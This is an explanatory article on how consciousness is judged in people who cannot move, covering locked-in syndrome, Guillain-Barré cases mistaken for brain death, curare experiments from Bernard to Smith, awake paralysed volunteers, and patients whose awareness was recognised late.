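# Judging consciousness in totally paralysed people: what later reports show

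## Total paralysis and the problem of judging consciousness

A person can be fully conscious but unable to move any muscle. Brainstem strokes, some nerve diseases and the paralysing drugs that anaesthetists use can all cause this. When the cause is injury or disease, neurologists call this locked-in syndrome, although most patients with that diagnosis keep some eye movement. Observers usually judge consciousness from behaviour. When a person cannot move, observers need other evidence, or they have to wait until the person recovers and can describe the period of paralysis.

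*A Case of Acute Motor Axonal Neuropathy Mimicking Brain Death* (Ravikumar, Poysophon and colleagues, 2016) describes a 60-year-old man who came to a community hospital short of breath. Within two days, weakness had spread from his legs to his face. By the fifth day his pupils no longer reacted to light, he did not gag or cough, and he took no breaths of his own on the ventilator. His physician feared that he met the criteria for brain death, and staff told the family that he would most likely die. Neurologists at a second hospital had doubts, because neither his history nor his scans showed an injury that could have destroyed the brain. They recorded his brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp (an electroencephalogram, or EEG) for 24 hours and found normal rhythms that reacted to stimulation. He had Guillain–Barré syndrome, an immune attack on the nerves outside the brain.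 On day 27 he began to follow commands with his mouth and tongue, and six months after admission he could sit in a chair and mouth words.

He was very probably conscious for at least part of the week in which he showed no sign of it. This is an inference from the EEG and the nature of the disease, because Ravikumar and colleagues do not record what he remembered. A stricter bedside examination would not have helped him. In the usual breathing test for brain death, doctors let carbon dioxide build up in the blood and watch for a breath. His breathing muscles did not work, so he would probably have met the threshold for brain death on that test too. Bedside tests of this kind all depend on a muscle to show the result, even if only the tiny one that narrows the pupil. He had lost every ordinary output channel, where an output channel is any route by which a mental state can change something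 that observers can read.

### From intention to movement

A deliberate movement begins in the motor cortex, a strip of the brain's surface. Fibres from its neurons run down through the midbrain in two thick bundles, the cerebral peduncles, and then through the front (ventral) part of the pons, the middle section of the brainstem. The corticobulbar fibres end in the brainstem, on the neurons that control the face, jaw, throat and tongue. The corticospinal fibres continue into the spinal cord. In both places the signal passes to a second neuron, whose long fibre runs through a nerve to a muscle and releases the chemical acetylcholine, which makes the muscle contract. A break anywhere along this route stops the movement.

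A stroke in the ventral pons can cut nearly all the descending motor fibres because they lie close together there. The usual cause is a blockage of the basilar artery, which feeds the brainstem. According to *Locked-in syndrome responding to endovascular treatment*, the damage interrupts the corticospinal and corticobulbar fibres but spares the reticular activating system, a network further back in the brainstem that keeps the cortex awake. Patients also keep their sense of touch. Maiese (2024), in *Locked-In Syndrome*, lists the centres in the pons that move the eyes sideways among the damaged structures. The midbrain, above the injury, controls vertical gaze, so a patient who can move nothing else can often still look up to mean yes.

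Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) destroys motor neurons in the cortex, brainstem and spinal cord. It starts with muscle weakness and wasting, and *Assessing consciousness in patients with locked-in syndrome using their EEG* describes how it can end in the loss of all voluntary movement. Patients usually lose control of their eyes last.

Guillain–Barré syndrome attacks the motor neurons' fibres in the nerves but leaves the cell bodies in place. It damages either the fibre's insulating sheath or, in the 60-year-old man's variant, the membrane of the fibre itself. When his doctors tested the nerves of his arms and legs on day 8, they got no motor response, but one sensory nerve still carried a weak, delayed signal. He may therefore have felt some of what people did to him.

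Saunders, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from a Severe Case of Fulminant Guillain–Barré Syndrome*, report a similar course in a 38-year-old man. He opened his eyes to command on arrival, but within 48 hours he had no brainstem reflexes and the lowest possible score on the Glasgow Coma Scale. About a year later he was walking independently. The researchers take his EEG as a sign that the cortex was working, but it is weaker evidence than in the older man's case because the rhythm did not react to stimulation. Neurologists call this pattern alpha coma because they also find it in people who are comatose after cardiac arrest. Saunders and colleagues also place the case close to a form of brainstem inflammation that does impair consciousness.

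Paralysing drugs occupy the muscle's receptors for acetylcholine, so the nerve's signal arrives but has no effect. This neuromuscular block does not affect the brain, and surgical patients lose consciousness only because the anaesthetist also gives other drugs. When those other drugs fail, the patient is awake but cannot move. *Mechanisms Underlying Disorders of Consciousness* treats such patients as the clearest example of how staff can mistake paralysis for unconsciousness.

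Whether an observer may reasonably assume that a paralysed person is conscious depends on where the paralysis originates. A drug that acts only on muscle, or a disease confined to the nerves, gives no reason to doubt it. A brainstem stroke gives some reason, because it destroys tissue next to the tissue that keeps the cortex awake, and a slightly larger stroke can damage both.

### The forms of locked-in syndrome

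Schnetzer, Steinbacher and colleagues (2023), in *The vascular locked-in and locked-in-plus syndrome*, trace the current division of locked-in syndrome into three forms to a 1979 proposal by Gerhard Bauer and colleagues. In the classic form, patients can only blink and move their eyes vertically. In the incomplete form, they also have some other voluntary movement, perhaps of a finger or the head. In the total form, they cannot move even their eyes. Damage to both cerebral peduncles can cause the total form if it also affects the fibres that control the eyes. In advanced ALS, neurologists call the same condition the completely locked-in state.

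Among 139 published cases in a review cited by Schnetzer and colleagues, 89 patients had the classic form, 46 had the incomplete form and only 3 had the total form. The last figure probably understates how often total paralysis occurs, because a patient who cannot move at all is counted only if somebody suspected consciousness and looked for it.

The total form of locked-in syndrome is awkward to diagnose. *Locked-in syndrome in Sweden, an explorative study of persons who underwent rehabilitation* sets out the American Congress of Rehabilitation Medicine's criteria for the syndrome: sustained eye opening, preserved basic cognition on examination, a very weak or absent voice, paralysis or severe weakness of all four limbs, and communication mainly by eye movement or blinking. A totally paralysed patient cannot communicate or show an examiner any cognition, so doctors have to turn to EEG. But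 consciousness is part of the definition of locked-in syndrome, so anyone who diagnoses it has already decided that the patient is conscious. The diagnosis therefore adds no evidence to the EEG on which that decision was based.

### How the diagnosis arose

The first known medical case was one of total paralysis. Camille Darolles, an intern in Paris, presented it in 1875 at a meeting of the Société Anatomique chaired by the neurologist Jean-Martin Charcot. The neurology reference MedLink's *Locked-in syndrome* (2004) records that the patient lived for only a few hours in this state. Alexandre Dumas and Émile Zola had already written characters who are paralysed, speechless and plainly aware. Some readers have credited them with discovering the syndrome, a claim that Walusinski (2025) sets out to qualify in *Le locked-in syndrome a-t-il été décrit par les romanciers avant les neurologues ?*

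For most of the next ninety years, doctors made the diagnosis mainly after death, when an autopsy revealed the lesion. Before mechanical ventilation, patients who could not breathe or swallow reliably seldom lived long enough for anyone to find a way to communicate with them. *Diffusion tensor imaging reveals diffuse white matter injuries in locked-in syndrome patients* notes that autopsies also taught neurologists much of what they know about which fibres the injury cuts.

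The New York neurologists Fred Plum and Jerome Posner introduced the name "locked-in syndrome" in their 1966 textbook on stupor and coma. (MedLink gives 1983, which is too late.) They defined the syndrome as a selective loss of outgoing motor signals that paralyses the limbs and the lower cranial nerves without affecting consciousness. Their definition gave doctors a condition to look for in living patients, though months or years can still pass before anyone recognises it.

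### Coma, unresponsive wakefulness and the minimally conscious state

Doctors can confuse locked-in syndrome with several other conditions. One is coma, which the medical humanities journal Hektoen International defines as "unrousable unresponsiveness". A patient with unresponsive wakefulness syndrome, the current name for the vegetative state, sometimes opens their eyes but shows no behavioural sign of awareness. A patient in the minimally conscious state does show such signs, which are slight or inconsistent but reproducible, but does not communicate effectively.

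| Condition | Awake | Conscious | What an observer sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coma | No | Presumed not | Closed eyes; nothing rouses the person |
| Unresponsive wakefulness syndrome | At times | No sign of it | Open eyes, reflexes and automatic movements |
| Minimally conscious state | Yes | At least partly | Occasional behaviour that looks deliberate |
| Classic locked-in syndrome | Yes | Yes | Answers by looking up or blinking |
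| Total locked-in syndrome | Yes | Yes | No voluntary movement |

"Unresponsive wakefulness syndrome" describes a patient's behaviour, whereas "locked-in syndrome" means that the patient is conscious. Some people who fit the first description are also conscious, including those with cognitive motor dissociation, who respond to commands with recorded changes in brain activity but no visible movement. At the bedside, a person with total locked-in syndrome can look exactly like someone with unresponsive wakefulness syndrome.

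The standard examination for disorders of consciousness, the Coma Recovery Scale-Revised, makes the confusion worse because it scores patients on behaviours such as following a command or tracking an object. Schnetzer and colleagues point out that a patient with total locked-in syndrome can produce none of these behaviours and would therefore be classified as having unresponsive wakefulness syndrome. This would be a false negative, since the patient is conscious, and more careful scoring could not prevent it.

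Movement can also mislead an examiner. *Do some people with a prolonged disorder of consciousness experience pain?* lists increasingly complex reactions, from the knee jerk to withdrawing a limb to grimacing with faster breathing, and classes all of them as automatic behaviours that provide no evidence of consciousness. An examiner therefore has to discount some of a patient's reactions as well as allow for what the patient cannot do.

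### When consciousness is impaired as well

A patient labelled "locked-in" may not be fully conscious. Schnetzer and colleagues reviewed the records of nine patients with vascular damage to the ventral pons, diagnosed at a specialist centre between 2007 and 2021. Two were fully conscious. The other seven had impaired consciousness of varying severity, a combination that neurologists have called locked-in plus syndrome since 2013. One of the seven could at first communicate by slight hand movements, could not communicate at all two and a half years later, and after another two and a half years could answer by nodding for a short period. Another opened his eyes but showed no sign of awareness on any test.

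A neuroradiologist who did not know how the patients had presented marked the damaged structures on their scans. In the two conscious patients, the brainstem lesion was roundish and stayed within the pons. In the others it tended to be longer, and in most of them it reached the midbrain, the thalamus (a relay deep in the brain with a large part in arousal) or the reticular activating system. Lesion volume was similar in the two groups, averaging 3.25 and 3.47 cubic centimetres. The pattern makes anatomical sense, but there were very few patients and the groups were barely separated on the measure of elongation. The longer of the two conscious patients' lesions scored 1.223, and the roundest of the others scored 1.226. The reticular activating system is also hard to pick out on an ordinary scan, so when damage is confined to the pons, it may not be possible to tell from the image alone whether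 the patient is conscious.

Seven out of nine is also not a reliable estimate of the proportion of locked-in patients with impaired consciousness, because the patients came from a single centre for severe neurological cases. Schnetzer and colleagues discuss a study of 100 patients that found multiple lesions in 28 per cent, and worse attention and planning among those patients, but it excluded people with impaired consciousness.

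The man who only opened his eyes is the hardest case in the series. Schnetzer and colleagues rejected total locked-in syndrome because his EEG suggested disrupted consciousness and he could still open his eyes. They also rejected unresponsive wakefulness syndrome because his damage was concentrated in the brainstem. The site of an injury may be a good reason for choosing a label or a treatment, but it does not show whether he had any experience. The only evidence they had on that question was his EEG, which was slow and reacted little, and his failure to communicate, though he might have been unable to.

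### Being awake, having experience, responding and remembering

Much of the confusion comes from failing to distinguish things that normally occur together. Being awake is a matter of arousal, in which the eyes open and the person goes through cycles of sleep and waking. Having experience means feeling, thinking or perceiving something, which can happen without being awake, as in dreams. Researchers also distinguish connected consciousness, the experience of events in the surroundings, from experience that is cut off from them. *Ketamine Across the Dose–State Continuum* uses this distinction to explain how a patient under the anaesthetic ketamine can have vivid experiences without perceiving the operating room.

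Being able to respond requires much more. According to *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization*, a person who answers a command has to perceive it, be sufficiently aroused, select an action and have a working motor pathway. Failure at any of these steps looks the same from outside. Remembering depends on other processes, which have to work both during the event and after it. A person can therefore experience something, and even respond to it, but later have no explicit recall of it, meaning no memory they can deliberately retrieve and describe.

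People who are not paralysed can also have experiences while unresponsive. In one experiment in *Foundations of Human Consciousness*, 39 healthy men received one of two sedating drugs, propofol or dexmedetomidine, until they stopped responding. In another, 37 men were studied during sleep. The researchers woke the men and immediately asked what they had experienced just before waking. Most described experiences generated by their own minds, and the researchers concluded that unresponsiveness rarely meant unconsciousness. These men were not locked in, and they were mostly unaware of the room. The result also depends on what they said after waking, when they might have mistaken a dream from the last few seconds for one that lasted the whole period. Still, it is a good reason not to treat unresponsiveness as a sign of unconsciousness.

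Locating consciousness in a period of paralysis means establishing whether the person had any experience, when it occurred, and what it was of. The timing is often hard to establish. NINDS's *Locked-In Syndrome*, a page from the US government's neurological research institute, notes that many patients begin in a coma and then wake up unable to move or speak. One of the two fully conscious patients in the Salzburg series had been unconscious when his stroke began. Such a patient may look much the same on the day before waking as on the day after. For the man with Guillain–Barré syndrome, the EEG makes it likely that he had some experience on the sixth day, but it cannot show whether he was awake the day before, when his physician raised the possibility of brain death, or whether he heard and understood anything said around him.

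## What awake volunteers reported after complete paralysis

A small number of healthy people, many of them anaesthetists, have let colleagues paralyse them completely while they were awake and have described the experience afterwards. Their reports are the cleanest human evidence on consciousness without movement. The man with Guillain–Barré syndrome was gravely ill, and nobody knows when in his worst week he was awake. A volunteer has a healthy brain, is awake and talking when the drug is given, and reports within minutes or hours, before much of the memory can fade. If volunteers describe what happened in the room while they were paralysed, the obvious explanation is that they were conscious at the time.

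This reasoning assumes that the drug paralyses people without clouding their minds. If it also clouded their minds, the volunteers' reports would be a poor guide to what paralysis alone does, and surgical patients who received the drug might need less anaesthetic or none. More than a century after the first experiments, doctors still disagreed about whether it had this effect.

### Curare and sensation

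Curare is a plant extract that South American hunters put on their arrows. In 1811 the London surgeon Benjamin Brodie applied it to guinea pigs, which stopped moving and then breathing while their hearts kept beating. He concluded, in a paper reprinted in the Wood Library-Museum's *Curare*, that the poison acted on the brain. The next year he kept a poisoned cat alive by inflating its lungs for more than two and a half hours. He described it as "perfectly motionless and insensible" for much of that time, and it later woke as if from sleep and walked away. But Brodie inferred insensibility from stillness, and the cat could not have moved even if it had felt something.

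In December 1854 the French physiologist Claude Bernard tied off the artery and vein of one of a frog's hind legs, so that no poison could enter it, and left the nerve intact. He then put curare under the skin of the frog's back. Within fifteen minutes the frog lay completely still. When he pinched a front foot, that foot did not move, but the shielded hind leg did. A signal had evidently travelled from the poisoned foot to the spinal cord and out to the only leg whose muscles could still respond. Curare had therefore spared the sensory nerves and the spinal cord.

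*L'apport des scientifiques français à l'anesthésiologie* (Cousin, 2000) shows that Bernard had at first believed the opposite, thinking in 1850 that curare disabled both sensory and motor nerves. He also continued to believe that it attacked the motor nerve itself. His younger colleague Alfred Vulpian corrected this, placing the block where the nerve meets the muscle. Bernard later adopted Vulpian's phrase that sensibility survives under curare but is mute.

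The frog's kick is weak evidence of feeling, however, because Bernard himself called it a reflex, and a reflex needs only the spinal cord. He based his claim about experience on dogs. A dog whose legs were already paralysed still moved its tail and eyes, which fail later, when someone called it. Bernard took this as clear proof that it heard. He concluded that the animal still heard and felt pain after those movements had gone and its breathing had stopped. He asked whether anyone could conceive of a more horrible suffering than that of an intelligence shut up alive in a corpse.

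The conclusion went beyond what he had observed, since the dog last responded before the period he was describing. It was still a reasonable inference for the next few moments, because nothing suggested that curare began to affect the brain just when the tail stopped moving. It could not hold for long, though, because a dog without artificial breathing would soon have lost consciousness from lack of oxygen.

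The animals showed no outward sign of any of this, and anyone judging by their behaviour would have thought they died gently. In *Études physiologiques sur quelques poisons américains* (1864), Bernard described a young dog that lay down as if tired, rested its head between its front legs with its eyes open and calm, and was dead eight minutes after the poisoned prick. He wrote that animals under curare showed no agitation or expression of pain.

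Britain's Parliament acted on the distinction twelve years later. Section 3 of the *Cruelty to Animals Act 1876*, as printed in the Irish Statute Book, required experimenters to keep an animal under an anaesthetic strong enough to prevent pain throughout any painful experiment. Section 4 added that curare did not count as an anaesthetic. Without that clause, an experimenter could have cited an animal's stillness as proof that he had complied. The clause is evidence of what legislators had come to accept, but it is not physiological evidence. Researchers could still use curare alongside a real anaesthetic, or without one if they obtained a certificate that insensibility would necessarily frustrate the experiment.

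### The doubt of the 1940s

The question arose again when doctors began giving curare to people. In the early 1930s the British physician Ranyard West injected small doses into 30 patients to try to relieve muscle rigidity. Most described a headache and slight giddiness. West found that these symptoms always came with a fall in blood pressure and that adrenaline relieved the headache, so they were not evidence that curare acted on the brain. But his patients were not completely paralysed, so their reports could not show what a full dose would do.

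Whether curare sedates patients became a practical question for anaesthetists after Harold Griffith and Enid Johnson published their account of its use in general anaesthesia in 1942. According to Curious Clinicians' *The Man Who Purposefully Paralyzed Himself*, the notes to a medical podcast episode, some clinicians believed that the drug was a sedative and operated on patients given curare with only a local anaesthetic or no anaesthetic. The notes describe this as a minority practice but give no numbers. The belief would have been hard to correct from ordinary experience in the operating theatre, because a patient who was awake and in pain under curare would have lain as still as one who was asleep.

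### Smith's experiment

Scott Smith, an American anaesthetist alarmed by this practice, had colleagues paralyse him with d-tubocurarine, a purified form of curare. They published the result in 1947 as *The Lack of Cerebral Effects of d-Tubocurarine*. They agreed beforehand that he would talk for as long as he could, then answer by moving whatever muscles still worked, and after that make mental notes. His colleagues also recorded his EEG.

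According to the timeline in Curious Clinicians, the first injection began at 2:11 pm on 10 January 1946. Smith felt slightly dizzy, with "quite a glow", but was wide awake. He began to have trouble closing his eyes and mouth. By 2:20 he could not speak, but he could nod and twitch his fingers, and he used those movements to tell his colleagues that he was awake and did not yet need a breathing tube. They gave him more of the drug. At 2:26 he was still answering questions correctly and could feel pain when they tested for it. He could no longer open his eyelids, and when his colleagues lifted them he saw double because his eyes did not move.

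Over the next twenty minutes he lost the rest of his voluntary movement and the ability to breathe. He received a total of 500 units over 33 minutes. At 2:45 his colleagues put a tube into his windpipe, and at 2:51 they gave the first dose of neostigmine, a drug that reverses the paralysis. He needed more doses over the next two hours, and by six o'clock he felt weak but otherwise normal. He dictated his mental notes as soon as he could speak. His memory was unimpaired, and his EEG had not changed.

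The agreed signals support Smith's later account that he stayed conscious. He answered correctly until his muscles failed, and his notes covered the time when he could not answer. Nothing about the drug or the EEG suggests that he lost consciousness at about the time he lost his last signal, or that he later filled the gap with false memories. Both would have to be true if curare had made him unconscious.

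His account of how it felt comes from more mixed sources. In an interview thirty years later, he recalled choking, feeling as if he were drowning, and panicking so strongly that he felt almost psychotic. He said he would have given anything for one deep breath. A memory that old, probably retold many times, is much weaker evidence than notes dictated the same afternoon. It also concerns the minutes before the tube went in, when he was short of air as well as unable to move.

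Smith's case alone refuted the claim that a paralysing dose of curare always produces unconsciousness, but it could not show that the drug never makes anyone drowsy. He knew what he was receiving, expected to stay awake and was presumably determined to notice as much as he could, so he might have missed a slight dulling of his awareness. This mattered little for surgery, because anaesthetists who wanted to keep using curare alone would still have needed a reason to think that their patients differed from Smith. By the 1950s the profession had accepted that paralysing drugs do not sedate.

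### Breathlessness without breathing muscles

Later researchers mostly assumed that volunteers would stay conscious. They used complete paralysis to find out which sensations depend on muscle.

In *Air hunger from increased PCO2 persists after complete neuromuscular block in humans*, Banzett, Lansing and colleagues (1990) raised the level of carbon dioxide in completely paralysed volunteers and found that they still felt air hunger, the distressing urge to breathe. Many physiologists had concluded that people feel short of breath only when their breathing muscles contract, because earlier volunteers under curare had tolerated long pauses in breathing. Banzett and colleagues objected that none of the conflicting evidence came from people under total block.

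Gandevia, Killian and colleagues (1993), in *Respiratory sensations, cardiovascular control, kinaesthesia and transcranial stimulation during paralysis in humans*, tested the same question in more detail with three fully conscious subjects. They passed a tube through each subject's nose into the windpipe, ventilated the subjects at normal levels of oxygen and carbon dioxide, and then paralysed them completely with a rapid injection of atracurium, more than 2.5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. They let carbon dioxide rise by having the subjects rebreathe their own air, rebreathe air with carbon dioxide added, or go without breaths altogether. They measured breathlessness on a ten-point scale.

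Staff may look for laboured breathing as a sign of distress, but a completely paralysed person on a ventilator cannot show it, because the machine moves the chest at the same rate whether the person is comfortable or desperate for air. Whether the person feels short of air may depend partly on how much carbon dioxide the ventilator removes, which staff can measure.

Partly paralysed volunteers provide a useful check because they can complain at the time. The anaesthesia blog post *Paralyzed while awake. Part 1* describes a 1989 experiment in which Pavlin, Holle and Schoene gave d-tubocurarine to six people, including themselves, until they needed help to keep their airways open. Their diaphragms still worked well, but partly blocked throats and difficulty swallowing made them anxious. In a recent study by Snoek and colleagues, six volunteers withdrew because of panic or discomfort, although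 they were only weak enough to have symptoms such as double vision. These reports make Smith's memory of choking easier to believe. They also suggest that some of the worst moments come while the paralysis is setting in, when the person is still trying to breathe and swallow with failing muscles.

### Trying to move

Volunteers have also tried to move while completely paralysed. People with a tired or half-paralysed arm often say that lifting it takes great effort. That feeling might come from the brain's command or from receptors in the straining muscle. *What do fully paralyzed awake humans feel when they attempt to move?* (1993) describes using neuromuscular block to distinguish between these explanations. A completely blocked muscle cannot contract or send back a signal of contraction, so any effort the person still feels must come from somewhere else.

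A study from Flinders University in Australia, *Visual experiences during paralysis* (2011), did the same for the eyes. Six volunteers sat in a reclining chair on a ventilator after an injection of 20 milligrams of cisatracurium. With the lights on, the researchers stood at the left and right edges of the volunteers' vision and asked them to focus on one face and then the other. In darkness, the researchers asked them to look away from a single point of light. The volunteers could not move their eyes, and they described what they had seen only after the researchers reversed the paralysis.

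In the light, four of the six saw the faces as clearly as if looking straight at them, and one had the illusion that the surroundings moved. In darkness, four saw the point of light move in the direction they were trying to look, and three of these could steer it at will. The researchers took this as support for the idea that visual perception draws directly on the command to move the eyes and does not require the eyes to move.

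To have these experiences, the volunteers had to hear an instruction, understand it and try to carry it out, while an observer saw a person whose body and eyes did not move. Their reports were also specific enough to link the experience to the block, because a light that drifts when one tries to look away from it requires paralysed eyes. A vague memory of having been awake could perhaps have come from the minutes before or after. The clearer view of the faces is harder to assess. The image still fell on the edge of the retina, where vision is poor, and the volunteers may have felt that they saw detail without being able to make it out. A test with unfamiliar letters instead of faces could have shown whether they could make out the detail.

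### An answer during the paralysis

In most of this work the volunteers described their experience only after the paralysis ended, so a sceptic can object that these later reports are the only evidence that they were conscious during it. The isolated forearm technique lets a person respond while still paralysed. An anaesthetist inflates a blood-pressure cuff around one arm, tightly enough to stop blood from flowing past it, and then injects the paralysing drug into a vein elsewhere. The drug spreads through the rest of the body but does not reach the muscles beyond the cuff. The nerves to that hand still carry commands, so the person can squeeze with it or raise a finger while every other voluntary muscle is limp.

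Bernard did essentially the same to his frog when he tied off the blood vessels of one leg. The frog's leg moved when he pinched the animal, but the spinal cord can produce that movement without the brain. A human volunteer can use the hand to answer questions, and answering correctly requires hearing, understanding and choosing. The method also has a time limit, because muscle and nerve stop working without blood. This happened more slowly in Bernard's frogs, whose shielded legs lost the ability to contract days before the poisoned ones did.

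Schuller and colleagues used the technique in 2015 with ten volunteers who worked in anaesthesia. *Paralyzed while awake. Part 1* describes how they paralysed each volunteer with succinylcholine and later with rocuronium, and how the volunteers answered questions with hand signals. They mainly wanted to test monitors meant to show how deeply a patient is anaesthetised. The monitors' readings fell although everyone was awake. According to *Paralyzed while awake. Part 2*, the underlying EEG lost only the traces of muscle activity and eye movement.

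Nine years later, Schuller, Voss and Barry (2024), in *Awake Total Neuromuscular Blockade as Experienced by Anesthesiologist Volunteers*, reported what the ten volunteers had felt. They noted that hardly anyone had studied what it is like to be awake under paralysing drugs, although the drugs had been in clinical use for more than seventy years. Succinylcholine brought "a profound heaviness throughout the body", while rocuronium felt no different from lying comfortably at rest. Many of the volunteers were anxious, and one thought he or she was going to die.

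The volunteers' reports differed between the two drugs, although the two kinds of paralysis look much the same from outside. A plausible physical reason is that succinylcholine makes muscle fibres twitch before it blocks them, and rocuronium does not. But the volunteers always received rocuronium second, and having already come through complete paralysis safely may have made it easier.

The hand signals and the later descriptions support each other. A signal shows that the volunteer understood a question at a particular minute, but it conveys little about what the experience was like. The later description can convey this, and the signals make it very hard to argue that the volunteer was unconscious at the time and invented everything afterwards. The signals do not confirm every detail, since a volunteer who later exaggerated the fear would have given the same answers by hand. A volunteer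 who can move one hand is not strictly totally paralysed, but that hardly matters here, because the cuff changes only what reaches the forearm, and it would be odd if consciousness depended on whether one hand could move.

### How far the volunteers' reports carry

Smith, Gandevia's three subjects, the six at Flinders and Schuller's ten make twenty people. The other experiments add some more, but the total is still small, and the volunteers were far from typical. Many were anaesthetists who knew the drugs well, and people who choose to go through this are probably calmer about it than most. The volunteers also knew why they could not move and that it would soon end, and the people around them knew that they were awake. These differences affect what they can tell us about how paralysis feels, but do not weaken the finding that they were conscious. Schuller and colleagues reasonably concluded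 that if a fully informed anaesthetist can panic within seconds, the experience must be worse for a patient who has no idea what has happened.

The paralysis also lasted only minutes, or at most a few hours including recovery, so the reports cannot show how weeks or years of it affect a person's thinking, sense of time or wish to communicate. Someone with advanced ALS may not have managed any movement for months.

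Most importantly, the volunteers had healthy brains. Their reports apply most directly to surgical patients who are awake under a paralysing drug, and fairly well to people with Guillain–Barré syndrome, although severe illness and lack of oxygen can also cloud the mind. They apply much less to people with a brainstem stroke, because the stroke may also impair consciousness, and healthy volunteers' reports can't show whether it has.

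## Patients whose consciousness was recognised late

Everyone in the room knows that a volunteer paralysed by an anaesthetist is awake, but doctors can take a long time to find out whether a patient who has just had a brainstem stroke is awake. In *The locked-in syndrome*, León-Carrión, Van Eeckhout and colleagues (2002) surveyed 44 members of ALIS, the French association for people with the syndrome, and found that diagnosis came an average of 78.76 days after the stroke or injury.

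The typical wait was probably shorter than the average. Some patients had no diagnosis for four years, according to ALIS's *Le Locked-In Syndrome* (2019), and in a group of 44, one such delay would account for about 33 days of the average. León-Carrión and colleagues say the diagnosis is usually made around the middle of the second month. Part of the delay may fall before consciousness returns, since some patients are in a coma at first, according to *Quelle vie après le locked-in syndrome ?* (Bruno, Pellas and colleagues, 2008). If a patient wakes on day 60 and is diagnosed on day 79, doctors have misjudged that patient for 19 days.

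In ALIS's 2002 figures, the first person to realise that the patient was conscious and could communicate with their eyes was a family member in 55 per cent of cases and a doctor in 23 per cent. Other papers put the relatives' share at 33 per cent, but that figure comes from a different survey. Bruno and colleagues report that in 2007, among 84 patients, doctors were first in 62 per cent of cases, relatives in 33 per cent and other people in 5 per cent. Doctors may have become better at spotting the syndrome, or the second survey may have reached different people. The 2002 answers also concerned events that had happened, on average, almost six years earlier.

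### Why relatives may notice first

Hordila, García-Bravo and colleagues (2024), in *Locked-in syndrome: A qualitative study of a life story*, interviewed a Spanish man and his wife. He had a stroke in 1999. Doctors knew he was conscious but told her he would never move anything except his eyes. During his nine months in hospital, she saw small movements she was sure were deliberate. The doctor said they were spasms and pointed out that her husband did not move when asked. Her husband later said he had tried at that moment and failed. She kept pointing out the movements, and the diagnosis eventually changed from classic to incomplete locked-in syndrome.

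The doctor sensibly asked for a movement, which is the obvious way to tell a deliberate one from a spasm. But one failure means little when a patient has only just begun to regain control of a muscle. The doctor probably watched for only a few minutes, whereas the wife had months to see the movement succeed. This account comes from the couple, and Hordila and colleagues did not interview the doctor.

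Families also want to see signs of awareness more than doctors do, and some will see signs that are not there. A family's suspicion that a patient is aware is a good reason to examine the patient again, but someone still has to test it.

### How often bedside examinations miss signs of consciousness

Several research teams have more thoroughly re-examined patients whom staff had diagnosed with unresponsive wakefulness syndrome. *Conscious While Being Considered in an Unresponsive Wakefulness Syndrome for 20 Years* (Vanhaudenhuyse, Charland-Verville and colleagues, 2018) lists the results. A 1991 study found signs of awareness in 11 of 62 patients, and a 1996 study found them in 17 of 40. In 2009, researchers compared the medical team's consensus with the Coma Recovery Scale-Revised and found that the team had missed signs of awareness in 18 of 44 patients. A 2015 study found them in 17 of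 41 patients who had carried the diagnosis for an average of five years.

These errors are common, but most of the misdiagnosed patients turned out to be minimally conscious, and few were fully conscious. They could also move enough for a better examination to detect their consciousness. A totally paralysed patient cannot pass either examination, so these comparisons cannot give an error rate for such patients.

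Two of the listed studies help to explain why relatives do well at recognising consciousness. In one, examining patients five times instead of once revealed signs of consciousness in 22 of 62 patients. In the other, researchers compared an experienced examiner's scores with those from an examination involving the person responsible for the patient, and 15 of 92 diagnoses changed. A relative at the bedside is familiar to the patient and sees them many times. Some of the gain from repeated examinations may be spurious, because a patient who moves at random has more chances to score a point in five examinations than in one.

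### What survivors described

A few people have recovered enough to describe the period before anyone recognised that they were conscious. The healthcare research firm Advisory Board summarises a 2020 *Guardian* report on Jake Haendel, an American who lost all movement after a brain disease linked to heroin. Julia Tavalaro, who had a stroke, wrote the memoir *Look Up for Yes* (1997), and Martin Pistorius, a South African who fell ill at twelve, wrote *Ghost Boy* (2011). The man whom Vanhaudenhuyse and colleagues examined in Liège was also recognised late as conscious, but he left no such account.

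| Patient | Time without recognised output | What ended it | What the patient later said about it | What others could confirm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Julia Tavalaro | Six years | Family and nurses thought she was aware | A memoir | That she could communicate |
| Martin Pistorius | More than ten years | A carer thought he was responding and pressed for an assessment | Awareness came back gradually in his teens | That he could choose symbols by looking at them |
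| Jake Haendel | Several months, until July 2018 | A doctor saw his wrist move and asked him to repeat it | He heard doctors discuss him and kept track of time by television programmes | Staff found his memories detailed and accurate |
| The man in Liège | 20 years | A roommate's family thought he was conscious, and specialists examined him | Nothing on record | That he could follow commands and answer simple questions |

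Haendel's account is the most useful because staff could compare it with what they knew. In May 2017 he found he could not move his arms properly, and brain scans showed severe damage to the white matter, the fibres connecting different brain regions. He entered intensive care in November and later lost all voluntary movement, including control of his gaze. Doctors expected him to die within weeks and sent him home for palliative care. He says he was fully alert, listened to doctors describe his brain damage as irreversible, and sometimes spent hours thinking about his funeral.

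In late June 2018 he noticed that he could move his eyes slightly. Doctors told him repeatedly that the movement was involuntary. On 5 July his primary care doctor saw his wrist move and said, "Do that again if you can." He did. Within days he was answering questions by blinking, and by the following spring he could speak.

The patient's wrist movement showed that he was conscious, when his eye movements had not, because the doctor asked him to repeat it. A single twitch could have been a spasm, but a second twitch straight after a request is hard to explain unless the patient heard and understood the request. Doctors could have asked him to repeat an eye movement a week earlier, and that might have worked.

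After he began to communicate, a speech therapist tested his thinking and realised that he "knew exactly what was going on". Staff had already assumed that he was at least partly aware, so they had not entirely failed to recognise his consciousness. But they were surprised by how much he remembered and how accurate it was. Advisory Board does not list which memories staff checked, and he could have learned some of the details afterwards from his family. Even so, a generally accurate account of many months is much stronger evidence of experience than a vague sense of having been awake.

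His scans showed widespread damage, unlike those of a typical brainstem stroke patient, and the damage was still visible after he had recovered. Without his report, most observers would probably have taken the scans as a sign that he was not conscious.

In The Healthy's *This Man’s Locked-In Syndrome Left Him Aware But Trapped in Coma-Like State*, Richard Marsh describes waking to the beeping of a machine with something lodged in his throat. He could not move even his eyeballs, but he felt someone put drops in his eyes and could see his wife at the edge of his vision. His doctors thought he was in a coma. The magazine tells the story as a series of dramatic scenes, so it is a poor source for exactly how long each stage lasted.

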